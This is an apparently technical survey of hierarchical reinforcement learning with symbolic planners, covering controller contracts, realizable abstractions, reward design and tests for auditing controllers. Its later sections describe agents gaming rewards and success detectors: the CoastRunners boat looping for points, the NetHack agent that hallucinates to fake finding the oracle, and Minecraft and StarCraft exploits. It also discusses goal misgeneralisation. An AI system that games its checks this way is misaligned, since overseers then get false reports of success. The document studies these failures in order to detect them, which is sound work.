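The most direct repair is to replace in-corridor with two symbols, one for each state. The planner can then correctly predict each plan's success rate and add a step that turns the robot toward the door when it is in B.

The labelling function now has to distinguish A from B, which may need a better sensor. The inspector also needs more data, because only 100 of the 1,000 logged arrivals are in B. The rate for B therefore has a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with 2 points for the combined rate.

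One split can also lead to others. Once A and B are separate, it matters which one each earlier controller reaches, so two spots in the storeroom that used to share a symbol may need separate ones too. As with exact bisimulation, the splitting could continue until the plan has too many symbols for a person to read.

The planner can instead track the previous symbol, which needs no new sensor because the log already contains it. In the corridor example this works as well as splitting, since every robot from the office stops in A and every robot from the storeroom stops in B. It still requires more data, because 20 symbolic states can form up to 380 ordered pairs, and each pair needs its own success rates.

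Remembering one previous symbol also isn't enough if the robot picked up mud three rooms ago. Cipollone and colleagues' planner also remembers only one previous state. They argue that earlier states matter much less and that including them would make the model far more cumbersome. That seems reasonable for doors and corridors, but less so for mud, fuel or remaining lives, which a robot can carry through any number of rooms.

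The two repairs also differ after retraining. If the retrained corridor controller now stops in B, the separate rates of 95% for A and 40% for B remain correct, and the inspector only has to remeasure how often the robot reaches each state. A planner with memory has stored a rate of 95% for "the door, after the office", and that rate is now wrong even though the door's controller has not changed.

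### Contracts between controllers

A contract guarantees that a controller succeeds with at least a certain probability from every detailed state in a specified entry region. Success means stopping inside the next controller's entry region. The next guarantee applies wherever the robot stops in that region, so the inspector can multiply the guaranteed probabilities without knowing the entry distribution (how often each entry state occurs).

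Five contracts that each guarantee 95% success guarantee only 0.95⁵ = 77% for the whole plan. To guarantee 95% for the plan, each contract would have to guarantee about 99%. A contract also can't guarantee more than the success rate from the worst state in its region, so if the region for the laboratory door includes both A and B, the limit is 40%. The designer could shrink the region to A, but then every controller that leads to the corridor has to stop in A.

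An engineer who retrains a controller has to check only that controller's contract. If it still holds, the plan's guarantee is unchanged. Checking a contract that required the corridor controller to stop in A would have revealed the bad retraining immediately.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) shows how to obtain such contracts for neural controllers. Its system, CLAPS, trains each controller together with a function that gives every state a score of zero or more. The score must be at most 1 in the entry region and at least λ in unsafe areas. Until the robot reaches the target region, the average score after the next step must be lower than the current score.

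A score that shrinks on average has at most a 1/λ chance of ever climbing from 1 to λ. With λ = 10, the robot therefore reaches its target safely at least 90% of the time. Žikelić and colleagues tighten this bound by using a limit on how much the score can rise in one step. Because each rise is small, a robot needs many steps to reach an unsafe area, and the average score keeps shrinking throughout. With typical values from their experiment, this raises the guarantee from 90% to about 92%.

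Researchers tested CLAPS on a simulated agent that moves through nine rooms, with random noise in every step. The entry regions were small squares in the middle of the rooms. A single controller trained for the whole trip sometimes hit a wall and couldn't be certified. CLAPS certified nine shorter trips, with guarantees between 57.7% and 75.1%. Its chosen route to the goal combines three of these, at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to an overall guarantee of about 33%. Another route combines five and would guarantee only about 20%.

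The 33% is a lower bound on the success rate. None of the trips that Žikelić and colleagues plotted along this route touched a wall, so the true rate is probably much higher, but the certificate doesn't show how much higher. They acknowledge that the bounds may not be tight and that the algorithm may fail to return a policy.

The guarantee is also hard to obtain. CLAPS could run for up to four hours on each short trip, even though the state was only a position on a flat map. It requires the exact equations of motion, and the proof assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the noise before it. A floor that stays wet all day violates this assumption, unless the state records that the floor is wet.

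Contracts need extra care when several controllers run at once. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez et al., 2023) uses the example of nine traffic lights, each of which has to keep its intersection free of congestion. Suppose each light's contract requires this only while the neighbouring intersections are clear. If all nine intersections are congested from the start, no light has broken its contract, because every contract's condition is false.

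Kazemi and colleagues avoid this circle by reasoning forward in time. If every intersection starts clear, and each one stays clear for one more step whenever its neighbours are clear now, then all of them stay clear. In a plan that runs one controller after another, each contract depends only on earlier steps, so the circle doesn't arise. It could arise in a system with several taxis if each taxi's contract assumed that the others would keep out of its way.

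### Training controllers to fit the planner's model

In the corridor example, the controllers came first and the planner's model had to match them. Cipollone and colleagues instead start with the model and ask whether anyone could train controllers that do at least as well as it predicts. They call the model a realizable abstraction if this is possible for every choice the planner might make.

Suppose the agent has entered group G from group G_p, and the planner chooses abstract action a. Let h̄ be the discounted probability, according to the model, that the agent next enters group G′. Let h_o be the same quantity for an actual option o that starts in the detailed state s. The model is realizable with tolerance β if there is an option for which:

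$$\bar h(G' \mid G_p, G, a) - h_o(G' \mid s) \le \beta \quad \text{for every entry state } s \text{ and every } G' \ne G$$

A similar condition with a tolerance α applies to the reward collected inside G. Both conditions limit only how far the option may fall short of the model's predictions, so it can do better. They apply to every entry state, which makes them a form of contract.

In one of their examples, a room has two entry states, 11 and 21 steps from the exit. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the discounted probabilities of leaving are 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57 and 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34. If the model predicts 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.09, the nearer entry state passes and the farther one fails, so the model isn't realizable. The designer would have to lower the prediction or divide the room differently.

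A weaker version of the definition averages over an entry distribution. In this example, the average reaches the required 0.51 if at least about 74% of arrivals are at the nearer entry state. The same controller in the same room can therefore pass under one plan and fail under another, depending on how often each plan brings it to the nearer entry state.

Cipollone and colleagues prove that if the model is realizable, there is a limit to how far the controllers' combined earnings can fall below the model's prediction, even if the designer trains each controller separately. But this limit is loose for ordinary tolerances. Their example leaves out a factor of 1 − γ that appears in the formal definition. When that factor is included, a tolerance of 0.09 allows a shortfall of 108 points with three groups and a discount of 0.95 at both levels, even though no value can exceed 20. A model that predicts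 no reward and no arrivals is also realizable, since any controller can match it. To rule out such models, Cipollone and colleagues also require that the model never underestimate what the best controllers could do.

The definition gives each controller the training target of collecting as much reward as it can in its group, subject to a minimum discounted probability of reaching each neighbouring group. This target links the controller directly to the planner's predictions, which a subgoal bonus alone does not do. The designer may need many more controllers, though, because a three-by-three grid of rooms has 24 combinations of room and exit but 68 combinations of entrance, room and exit. Rooms with the same layout can share controllers.

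The RARL algorithm trains the controllers one at a time. If a controller earns much less than the model predicted, RARL lowers the predicted reward and plans again. It doesn't correct the transition probabilities in the same way, but assumes from the start that controllers can achieve them to within the tolerance. RARL therefore gives an inspector less help predicting where the robot will end up than how much reward it will earn. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

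RARL uses the weaker definition, so each controller learns from the entry distribution at the time of its training. Each new controller can change where the others start. Cipollone and colleagues assume that the old controllers still meet their targets afterward, and call this a "marginal issue". The corridor example suggests it can be a large one. Training for every entry state would avoid the problem, but then the worst entry state would limit what the planner could predict.

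## When the plan leaves out what the controller is rewarded for

A controller can stop in the right place every time and still perform badly on the way there. The environment's reward depends on what happens along the route, but a plan layer's symbols often don't represent those events, and the controller may be training on a different reward from the environment's.

### Two routes to the same symbols

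In the office world of Illanes and colleagues, the robot loses 1 point for an ordinary step and 10 for a step onto a marked cell. Suppose it can reach the coffee machine in four steps by crossing one marked cell, or in eight by going around it.

| Route | Environment reward | Value of a 1-point bonus on arrival (γ = 0.9) | Symbol at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across, 4 steps | −13 | 0.73 | have-coffee |
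| Around, 8 steps | −8 | 0.48 | have-coffee |

A controller that trains only on the arrival bonus takes the shortcut and loses 5 points of the environment's reward on every trip. The plan is "get-coffee" and its prediction is correct whichever route the robot takes. More training only makes the robot take the shortcut more reliably.

If the log gives each trip's length and total reward, an inspector can work out the number of 10-point penalties. A trip of d steps with k such penalties earns −d − 9k, so a four-step trip that earns −13 points includes exactly one penalty. But walking into a wall also carries a 10-point penalty in this world, so she still can't tell what the robot did wrong.

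Some systems remove the longer route before the robot starts learning. In *SAGE*, Chester, Dann and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier method, DARLING, that finds the plans with close to the fewest steps and removes every other action from the learner's choices. They object that a short plan may earn much less reward than the best plan. If the cutoff here were six steps, the robot could never learn to go around the marked cell, however often it incurred the penalty.

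### When the best policy avoids the goal

Illanes and colleagues' system rewards reaching the user's overall goal in the same way as reaching an option's subgoal. It adds a bonus R to the environment's reward on arrival and gives no reward afterward. The policy that maximizes this reward may never reach the goal. They call a policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and they prove three theorems about when the optimal policy does what the user asked.

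| Reward for each step | Bonus R | Discount γ | Must a proper policy exist? | The optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 0 | 1 | Yes | Is proper and has the lowest expected cost |
| 0 | 1 | Below 1 | Yes | Is proper and takes the fewest expected steps |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No | Has the highest probability of reaching the goal |

The argument for the first row is that a policy with some chance of never arriving could accumulate penalties forever, so its expected total would be minus infinity, while a proper policy's total is finite. In the last row, the only reward is one undiscounted point for arriving, so a policy's value equals its probability of arriving. Arriving sooner doesn't increase that value. Of the three formulas, only the first would make the robot go around the marked cell.

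The claim about the fewest expected steps seems too strong when durations are random. Suppose one route always takes 5 steps, and another takes 1 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 5.5. With γ = 0.9, the bonus is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 on the first route and (1 + 0.9⁹)/2 ≈ 0.694 on the second, so the optimal policy takes the second route even though it is slower on average. The policy still reaches the goal with certainty, which is the more important half of the theorem.

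Illanes and colleagues also warn about formulas outside the table, including one that combines negative rewards with a discount below 1. At γ = 0.9, losing 1 point per step forever gives a total discounted loss of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the only way into the office is a step that loses 12 points and reaches the goal, the optimal policy is to stay outside. Starting farther away makes no difference, because the robot faces the same choice when it gets to the door. It would go in if γ were 0.95, which raises the loss from waiting to 20, or if the bonus were more than 2 points.

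The robot can also stay out without discounting if the episode has a time limit. Waiting until the end incurs a penalty of 10 with ten steps left and 1,000 with a thousand left, so a robot that observes the time remaining might enter from a square early in an episode but stay out from the same square near the end.

Positive rewards can also compete with the goal. At γ = 0.9, a spot that gives 1 point per step is worth 10, so the robot won't leave it for a goal that gives a bonus of 5 and stops those rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, retells a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent trained on the game's score circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. It scored 20% more than human players on average.

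If the controller waits at the office door instead of entering, the plan layer's log would show a series of deliver-coffee attempts that ran out of time. An inspector would probably conclude that the controller hadn't learned the task, but she can check this if the controller stores action values. Accurate values at the door would be −10 for waiting and −12 for entering. Waiting is the better action under this reward, so more training won't help and the designer has to change the reward.

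The guarantees in the table extend to plans. If the operators are correct, a plan exists and the reward has one of these forms, then the best policy that follows the plan also reaches the goal with certainty. But it may earn less reward than a policy that doesn't follow the plan. Illanes and colleagues prove that the best policy restricted to a fixed sequence earns no more than the best one restricted to a partial-order plan, which earns no more than the best one that chooses freely among the options, which earns no more than the optimal policy.

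### A fixed goal and a falling reward

The goal itself can also become a poor target when rewards change. Lyu and colleagues tested this by adding a coupon to the taxi's 5-by-5 grid. The taxi could collect it once per trip for 10 points. The experiment ran through ten tasks of 2,000 episodes each. Delivering the passenger earned 50 points in the first task and 5 points less with each new task.

In the first seven tasks, the best plan was to collect the coupon and then deliver the passenger. From the eighth task on, a delivery was worth 15 points or less, and the best plan was to collect the coupon and leave the passenger waiting. The extra driving must therefore have reduced the score by between 15 and 20 points.

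SDRL's planner has no fixed goal, while its predecessor, PEORL, always had the goal of delivering the passenger. Both learned the best plan for the early tasks, though SDRL took longer because it first had to discover that deliveries earned points. At the eighth task, SDRL switched to collecting only the coupon, while PEORL kept delivering. By the tenth task, when a delivery earned 5 points, PEORL was losing between 10 and 15 points per trip. These results are averages over ten runs.

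Lyu and colleagues count this in SDRL's favour, which is fair if the reward expresses what the taxi's owner wants. If the owner wants passengers to get home, PEORL did the right thing and the reward was wrong. An inspector can see from SDRL's plan that the taxi has abandoned the passenger, because the plan stops listing the delivery. PEORL's plan stays the same throughout, so she can't tell from it that deliveries have started to lose money.

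In SAGE, a system by Chester and colleagues, a neural network chooses a symbolic goal for the planner. In their taxi world, passengers appear near the top left of the map and want to go to the bottom right. After each delivery, a scripted planner whose goal was always to deliver the current passenger waited at the bottom right. SAGE learned to return to the top left, and it did better than the script on maps of three sizes, with three runs for each. An inspector can read the goal the network sets, such as delivering a passenger and ending up on a certain square, but she can't read why it chose that square, because the planner's model doesn't include what the network has learned about where passengers appear.

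### Detectors that accept the wrong thing

In the examples so far, every symbol the log showed as true was true. But a controller can learn to satisfy a subgoal's detector without achieving the intended result, as in the invented case of the explorer who brushes past the key. Clear documented cases from hierarchical or goal-conditioned agents are hard to find. The best-documented cases come from agents with no planner above them, but their success detectors serve the same purpose as a subgoal's detector.

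*Motif* (2023) describes an agent for the dungeon game NetHack whose reward came partly from a language model's preferences among the game's messages. One task was to find the oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations, but the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes. However, it almost never left the first level. It killed a monster called a yellow mold, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. Then it stood peacefully beside a monster until the monster looked like the oracle. The task's success detector recorded a success because it checked only the appearance of nearby characters.

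*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains why training doesn't steer away from such tricks. To the agent, a flaw in the reward is part of how the environment works, and using it is as valid as any other way of earning reward. Whether an agent finds the flaw can depend on small details. In *Motif*, when the language model's prompt was reworded without changing its meaning much, the agent learned to go down and find the real oracle. It also did well with the original prompt and a detector that rejected hallucinations, though it succeeded less often.

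Dharna and colleagues describe a similar trick in Minecraft. OpenAI had trained an agent with rewards for obtaining items on the way to better tools. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use it, but the reward function counted it. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table this way and then couldn't make a pickaxe, because that takes a real table.

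In a plan layer, the false table would probably be discovered the same way as the explorer's false key, when the next operator failed. The false oracle would be harder to catch because finding the oracle ended the task, and no later step depended on it.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest case in a system with a symbolic task layer. A reward machine is a small automaton whose states track progress through a task and determine the reward. In the paper's experiments, the agent couldn't see the true symbols, so it had to estimate which state the machine was in.

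One estimation method treats every observation as independent evidence. Suppose a mining robot digs in a cell that it gives a 0.3 chance of containing gold. After two digs there, its estimated chance of having gold is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after ten it is 0.97. The true chance is still 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contains gold. The robot learned to dig repeatedly in one place. In a kitchen-cleaning task, an agent using the same method often stayed in the foyer while its estimated chance of having dealt with the dishes, stove and rubbish kept rising.

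A second method uses only its single best guess. A car using this method often reversed through a red light, which its forward-facing camera couldn't see. Training used the true reward, including a penalty for running the light, so these agents weren't exploiting a faulty reward. Their estimates of progress misled them, and would mislead an inspector too. Li and colleagues got much better results from a network that estimates progress from the whole history of observations. It performed about as well as an agent with the true symbols, but training it required 2,000 episodes with correct labels for most of the tasks.

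### Adding costs to the plan or to the training

One repair is to give each operator a value that reflects the reward the controller earns when executing it. SDRL learns such values, and its planner used them to detect that deliveries were no longer worthwhile. In the office, suppose the controller's trip to the nearest coffee machine earns −13 and a second machine is ten steps away by a route with no marked cells. With operator values, the planner chooses the second machine and gains 3 points. Going around the marked cell to the first machine would gain 5, but no operator represents that route, so the planner can't select it.

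To change the route, the designer has to change what the controller trains on. Illanes et al. and Chester et al. both train the controller on the environment's reward plus a bonus for completing the subtask. Without discounting, the bonus is worth the same on both routes to the coffee, so training favors the route that scores −8 over the one that scores −13.

With discounting, a large bonus can bring the shortcut back. If γ = 0.9 and the robot meets the marked cell on its second step, the two routes are worth:

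$$\text{across: } -11.54 + 0.729R \qquad\quad \text{around: } -5.70 + 0.478R$$

The shortcut is better once the bonus R exceeds about 23, so the robot takes the clean route when R is 20 and the shortcut when R is 30. SDRL's general formula uses a large bonus, which replaces the environment's reward on the final step. The controller is therefore not trained on any penalty that falls on that step.

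A penalty can also arrive after the subtask that caused it has ended. In Li and colleagues' driving task, the penalty for running a red light is delayed, so if a designer ended the subtask at the far side of the crossing, another controller might already be running when the penalty arrived. Even without delays or discounting, training each subtask on the true reward can produce a poor trip overall, as happened with the recursively optimal robot in the two-room example.

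When this repair works, the robot behaves better but the plan still reads "get-coffee". An inspector can't tell from the plan whether anyone has made the repair, so the log should include the environment's reward for each option.

### Symbols for side effects

A designer can make the route visible by adding a symbol, stepped-on-marked, that becomes true when the robot touches a marked cell and then stays true. This adds one bit of memory to the state. The two routes then end in different states, and the goal can require the symbol to be false.

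The symbol also creates dead ends, because after one misstep no policy can reach the goal. No proper policy then exists, so the two theorems that need one no longer apply. Suppose a four-step route runs beside a marked cell, which the robot slips onto on 10% of trips, and an eight-step route avoids the cell. With a 1-point bonus and γ = 0.9, the four-step route is worth 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.66 and the eight-step route 0.48, so the robot takes the shorter one. With the same plan and goal but no discounting, the values are 0.9 and 1, so it takes the longer one.

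A more basic limit is that designers can add symbols only for harms they have thought of. Suppose a third, five-step route to the coffee crosses a freshly varnished floor, and neither the symbols nor the reward mentions varnish. A controller trained only for speed takes the four-step route and avoids the varnish. Once the designer forbids marked cells, the fastest permitted route is across the varnish. The log now shows that the robot got the coffee without touching a marked cell, which looks like an improvement even though the robot damages the floor on every trip.

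This happens because training selects among all the routes that the symbols permit and the reward does not penalise. An unlisted harm might occur only by accident if it saves no time, but if it does save time, training favours the routes that cause it. Each new symbol rules out one kind of shortcut and leaves the controller to find the next-fastest.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study training on an imperfect substitute for the true reward. They call the substitute unhackable if earning more of it can never mean earning less of the true reward. They show that leaving out some terms and rewarding only a narrow task usually fails to achieve this. If every policy is possible, including randomised ones, a substitute that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. A designer can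 still restrict which policies the controller may use, but the small scope of a task like "get the coffee quickly" is not enough to make rewarding it safe.

The absence of exploits so far is weak evidence that no loophole remains. Dharna and colleagues note that earlier algorithms on the NetHack task had not found the hallucination trick, perhaps because they explored less well. A detector that passes every test with one controller can therefore still fail with a more capable one.

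They also describe two loopholes in a StarCraft II benchmark. Agents rewarded for damaging the enemy learned to let its shields recover so they could damage the shields again. In experiments without that reward, the agents learned to leave the area where the learned controllers were in charge. The game's built-in AI then took over and won the battles for them. A plan layer would have logged "enemy defeated", and the symbol would have been true. The researchers saw rewards rising and thought training was going well until they looked at what the agents were doing.

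## Testing whether the plan describes the controller

Watching an agent is more useful if the inspector first writes down a specific claim and a result that would refute it. For the taxi's pickup controller, the claim might be that the taxi always drives to the passenger named in the plan. A single trip to a different passenger would refute it.

An audit can consist of several such tests. Some adapt published work, and others follow directly from the definitions of an operator and of bisimulation.

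| Claim | Test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The operator predicts how the symbols change | Compare its effects with the symbols before and after each logged run | Illanes and colleagues define the requirement |
| The planner can treat states with the same symbols alike | Start the option from pairs of such states and compare end states, rewards and durations | Follows from the bisimulation conditions |
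| The command determines where the controller goes | Keep the state the same and change the subgoal | Adapted from Foutter and colleagues' work on driving models |
| The controller reacts only to what the symbols describe | Keep the symbols the same and change another detail | Follows from the definition of a state abstraction |
| The controller changes only what the operator lists | Compare the full detailed state before and after a run | Follows from the STRIPS assumption |

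### Running the tests

The first test needs only a log. For each run of pickup(p1), the inspector applies the operator's effects to the starting symbols and compares the result with the symbols at the end. The pickup operator that Kokel and colleagues printed would fail whenever the taxi had to drive, because it leaves the taxi in two places at once. A mismatch doesn't show whether the operator, the controller or the labelling function is wrong, so the inspector also has to check the raw recordings of some runs, including a few that passed, since a labelling error can hide a failure.

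A log covers only the situations that the plan produced. RePReL's log, however long, would never include an attempt to pick up p1 with p2 already in the taxi, which the printed operator wrongly allows. To find this mistake, the inspector has to put p2 in the taxi herself, call pickup(p1) and see what happens. This test and the others require a simulator, or a robot that she can place in a chosen state.

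For the second test, suppose the planner's symbols don't record which square the taxi is in. The inspector starts pickup(p1) once from the square next to passenger p1 and once from four squares away. Both runs end with p1 aboard, but the rewards are −2 and −5, so the pair fails the reward condition.

She will find more failures if she picks pairs of states that differ in something the controller needs. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) uses a game like *The Legend of Zelda* in which the hero, Link, can attack the monster Ganon only when facing it. None of the paper's symbols records which way Link is facing, so two states with Link beside Ganon can have identical symbols even though in one of them he has to turn around before attacking.

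The third test leaves the taxi and both passengers where they are and changes pickup(p1) to pickup(p2). If the inspector chooses the passenger at random each time, a taxi that ignores the command will reach the right one about half the time. It would make twenty correct trips in a row only about once in a million attempts, so the test requires few trips.

A test of whether the plan describes the controller has to check each command separately, because a controller can complete the whole task without following the commands. *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) puts a STRIPS planner above a single neural policy for a robot arm. In one task, the plan clears a desk by specifying blocks by colour, one at a time, for the arm to pick up and put in a bin. The system cleared the desk in 90% to 94% of episodes. A policy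 that always grabbed the nearest block, whatever colour the plan specified, would clear the desk just as well. This probably didn't happen, because the training reward depended on reaching the stated subgoal, but the completion rate can't rule it out.

The fourth test changes what is on the screen without changing the symbols or the plan. Suppose the pickup controller sees the whole screen, and in training the passenger always waited on a patch of red paint. The inspector moves the paint to another corner and leaves the passenger where she is. If the taxi now drives to the paint, the controller has learned something other than fetching passengers. The inspector can skip this test if the controller's input leaves out the paint, as RePReL's would.

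The fifth test checks for changes that nobody listed. Another of Prakash and colleagues' tasks was to move two blocks apart. An agent without a planner succeeded in 80% of episodes, but they noticed that it had learned to knock one block away from the table. The symbol for "close" had correctly become false. A routine comparison of the blocks' positions before and after each run would have caught the knocked block even if nobody had been watching.

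### How many runs are enough

If a controller fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and n = 100, this is about 4.8%. An inspector who sees no failures in 100 runs can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. For other numbers of runs, the limit is:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last column of the table applies this to a plan that calls the same operator ten times, assuming each call fails independently at the limiting rate.

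| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that all ten calls succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 74% |
| 300 | 1% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99% |

One failure in 100 runs raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%. If the inspector tests 20 operators and wants to be 95% confident in all 20 limits together, 100 runs of each without a failure give a limit of about 6% per operator.

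These figures follow from elementary probability if the runs are independent. If neither the controller nor the simulator has any randomness, the same start always gives the same result, so 100 repeats of one start count as a single run. Retesting can also let an unreliable controller pass by chance. If an engineer submits 20 versions of a controller, one after another, and each fails 3% of the time, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets through 100 runs without a failure.

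Detecting a small difference in success rate between two start states takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level, the inspector needs about 430 runs from each state. About 15 from each are enough to detect a drop from 95% to 40%. She shouldn't test every pair of states and report whichever ones differ, because 25 squares make 300 pairs, and about 15 of them would look different by chance even if the taxi did equally well from every square.

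These limits also apply only to the mix of start states in the tests. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) notes that results under one distribution guarantee nothing about another, but shows that one set of runs can serve several distributions if they overlap enough. Suppose four plans each fetch 70% of their passengers from one corner and 10% from each of the other three. The inspector starts a quarter of her runs with the passenger at each corner. For the plan that fetches mostly from red, she gives each run at red a weight of 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 and every other run a weight of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. By the paper's formula, testing all four plans on the same runs takes roughly twice as many runs as testing one plan, whereas testing them separately takes four times as many. (The formula also includes a factor that grows slowly with the number of plans.) Weighting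 cannot make up for a start state that the tests never include.

Wu and colleagues' result for claims without exceptions is much less encouraging. They consider Boolean circuits of limited size with n input bits, where the tester sees only the circuit's outputs. The tester needs on the order of 2ⁿ/M tests to reliably distinguish a perfect circuit from one that is wrong on M inputs, however she chooses them. With 20 bits there are about a million possible inputs. If a controller fails on 100 of them, 1,000 random tests will miss every failure 91% of the time.

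Wu and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires some known structure linking the model to its tasks, which a plan layer can provide. When RePReL's pickup controller starts, its input is one of 25 squares for the taxi and one of four waiting places for the passenger, so there are 100 possible inputs. Actions in the taxi world have no random outcomes, so one run from each input shows whether the controller ever fails. 100 successful runs can therefore establish that this controller never fails, but they would leave a 3% failure rate possible for a controller that takes the whole screen as input. This reasoning requires that nothing outside the controller's input affects the outcome, and a second passenger aboard would break that condition.

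### Fitting operators to an agent that has no planner

An inspector can also test an agent that has no plan layer and write operators from the results. The 2021 algorithm by Verma and colleagues does this for games without random outcomes. The user supplies the symbols and a program that detects them. The algorithm gives the agent random tasks, records the detailed states it passes through, translates them into symbols and removes repeats. Each remaining change of symbols becomes a candidate capability, such as defeating Ganon.

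The algorithm then finds each capability's preconditions and completes its effects. A capability may require a given symbol to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The algorithm picks two of these possibilities, looks for a situation in which they predict different results, and asks the agent to get from one state to another. If Link can go from a state with a live Ganon beside him to the same state without Ganon, the capability can't require Ganon to be dead beforehand, so the algorithm discards that possibility.

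Verma and colleagues prove that the capabilities they learn are realizable, which means only that some sequence of primitive actions would produce the stated effects. The agent's policy might never choose that sequence. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any detailed state to any other state described by the same symbols. The office robot that can't clean its muddy wheels violates this assumption. The experiments used hand-coded policies and search programs in four games, so they don't show how well the method works on trained networks.

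*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extended the approach to random outcomes. Its system, QACE, starts with the names of the agent's capabilities and learns an operator for each. In the paper's example, a café robot can try to pick up an item if it is next to the item, has charge and has an empty arm. It gets the item 70% of the time and loses its charge 20% of the time, and otherwise nothing changes.

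QACE first identifies which outcomes are possible, again by finding tests on which two candidate operators disagree. It then estimates the probability of each outcome by counting how often it occurs. In the experiments, QACE ran each test policy five times. An outcome with a 10% probability has a 59% chance of not occurring in five runs, but QACE pools the runs from all its tests.

Verma and colleagues tried QACE on five simulated agents, including the café robot, a warehouse robot and a controller for several lifts. The learned probabilities were close to the true ones for all five. On four of the agents, they could compare QACE with GLIB, an earlier method that explores by setting the agent distant goals. QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that GLIB's more successful version took to reach its final accuracy, although GLIB was slightly faster on the warehouse robot, which had only two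 capabilities. They also warn that methods that learn only from logs can produce wrong operators because they can't set up situations missing from the logs, such as a fetch with another passenger already aboard.

QACE's five agents were planning systems, not trained networks. Its proof assumes that the symbols are detailed enough to describe how the agent behaves, so it doesn't cover a robot whose success depends on an angle to the door that the symbols don't record. Even so, an inspector could try QACE on a plan layer. She would give it the operators' names, let it learn operators from the controllers' behaviour and compare them with the ones the designer wrote. Each difference would point to a mistake in an operator or a fault in a controller.

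The most recent version, PCML, no longer requires researchers to supply a list of capabilities. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability by an intent, a condition the agent tries to make true. PCML learns everything that might change in the symbols when the agent tries. The paper's example is a robot that intends to clean a location, has a vacuum cleaner, and is either charged or at the charger.

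| Probability | Location | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Clean | Robot no longer charged |
| 25% | Clean | Robot at the charger |
| 25% | Not clean | Robot no longer charged |

An operator whose only effect was "clean" would leave out both the failures and the flat battery.

PCML keeps two models while it learns. The pessimistic model predicts results only from symbolic states where the agent's attempts have been observed. The optimistic model extends each rule to every state where no observation has contradicted it. PCML looks for a test on which the two models' predictions differ greatly, runs it and updates both. At the end it returns the pessimistic model, so an inspector won't mistake a guess for an observation. Bramblett and colleagues applied the method to several kinds of agent, including some that use language models. PCML requires a simulator that can return to any earlier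 state.

PCML's rules can still hide differences that matter. It groups symbolic states by the set of outcomes seen from each, regardless of how often each outcome occurred. Suppose cleaning succeeds 95% of the time by day and 40% at night, and a symbol records whether it is day or night. Both situations have the same two possible outcomes, so under Bramblett and colleagues' definition they would share a rule with one averaged probability. Bisimulation would separate them. An inspector with the raw data can count the two cases separately.

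In all three systems, people still have to supply the symbols. Verma and colleagues cite work by Sreedharan and colleagues on post-hoc symbolic explanations as one way to learn which concepts a user has.

### Aims that no operator mentions

The controller that drives to red paint has learned to steer, avoid walls and take short routes. In a new setting it keeps these abilities but uses them to reach the wrong place, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. This is harder to notice than ordinary incompetence because the controller succeeds every time in the situations it trained on and looks just as skilled when it goes wrong.

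An inspector can test what the taxi is aiming for in the same way that QACE chooses between two operators. She lists the aims that would explain its behaviour so far, such as reaching the passenger, the paint or the nearest corner. She finds a start state from which each aim leads to a different square. Without randomness, one run rules out at least two of the three. But she can test only the aims she has thought of. If the taxi is actually following a building's shadow, and the shadow covers the passenger's corner in every test, all the results will seem to show that it is looking for the passenger.

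A controller may also prepare for a step that the plan hasn't reached. Suppose an office has two coffee machines, and the get-coffee controller can see where the coffee has to go next. The inspector changes only the delivery address, keeping the robot's position and the get-coffee command the same. If the robot now goes to the other machine, the controller is taking the next step into account, although the get-coffee operator doesn't include it. This can be useful, and SCALAR trains its skills to do it to some extent. But a success rate for get-coffee measured with one delivery address may not apply to another.

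None of these tests can show whether the network makes a plan of its own before it moves. Two networks might choose the same action in every state, one by looking ahead and the other by having memorised what to do. To distinguish them, a researcher has to examine their internal activity. She could search for a pattern that predicts the robot's later moves, change it and check whether the moves change to match. If the pattern predicted a different destination from the one in the symbolic plan, the inspector would be warned before the robot moved.

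### Whether readers can predict the agent

In 2021, Verma and colleagues tested whether their capability descriptions help people understand an agent. They recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them into two equal groups. One group read descriptions of the keystrokes in the Zelda-like game, and the other read descriptions of six learned capabilities. Everyone then answered the same five questions. Each question showed two pictures of the game and asked which of five sequences would lead from the first to the second. The sequences consisted of keystrokes for one group and capabilities for the other.

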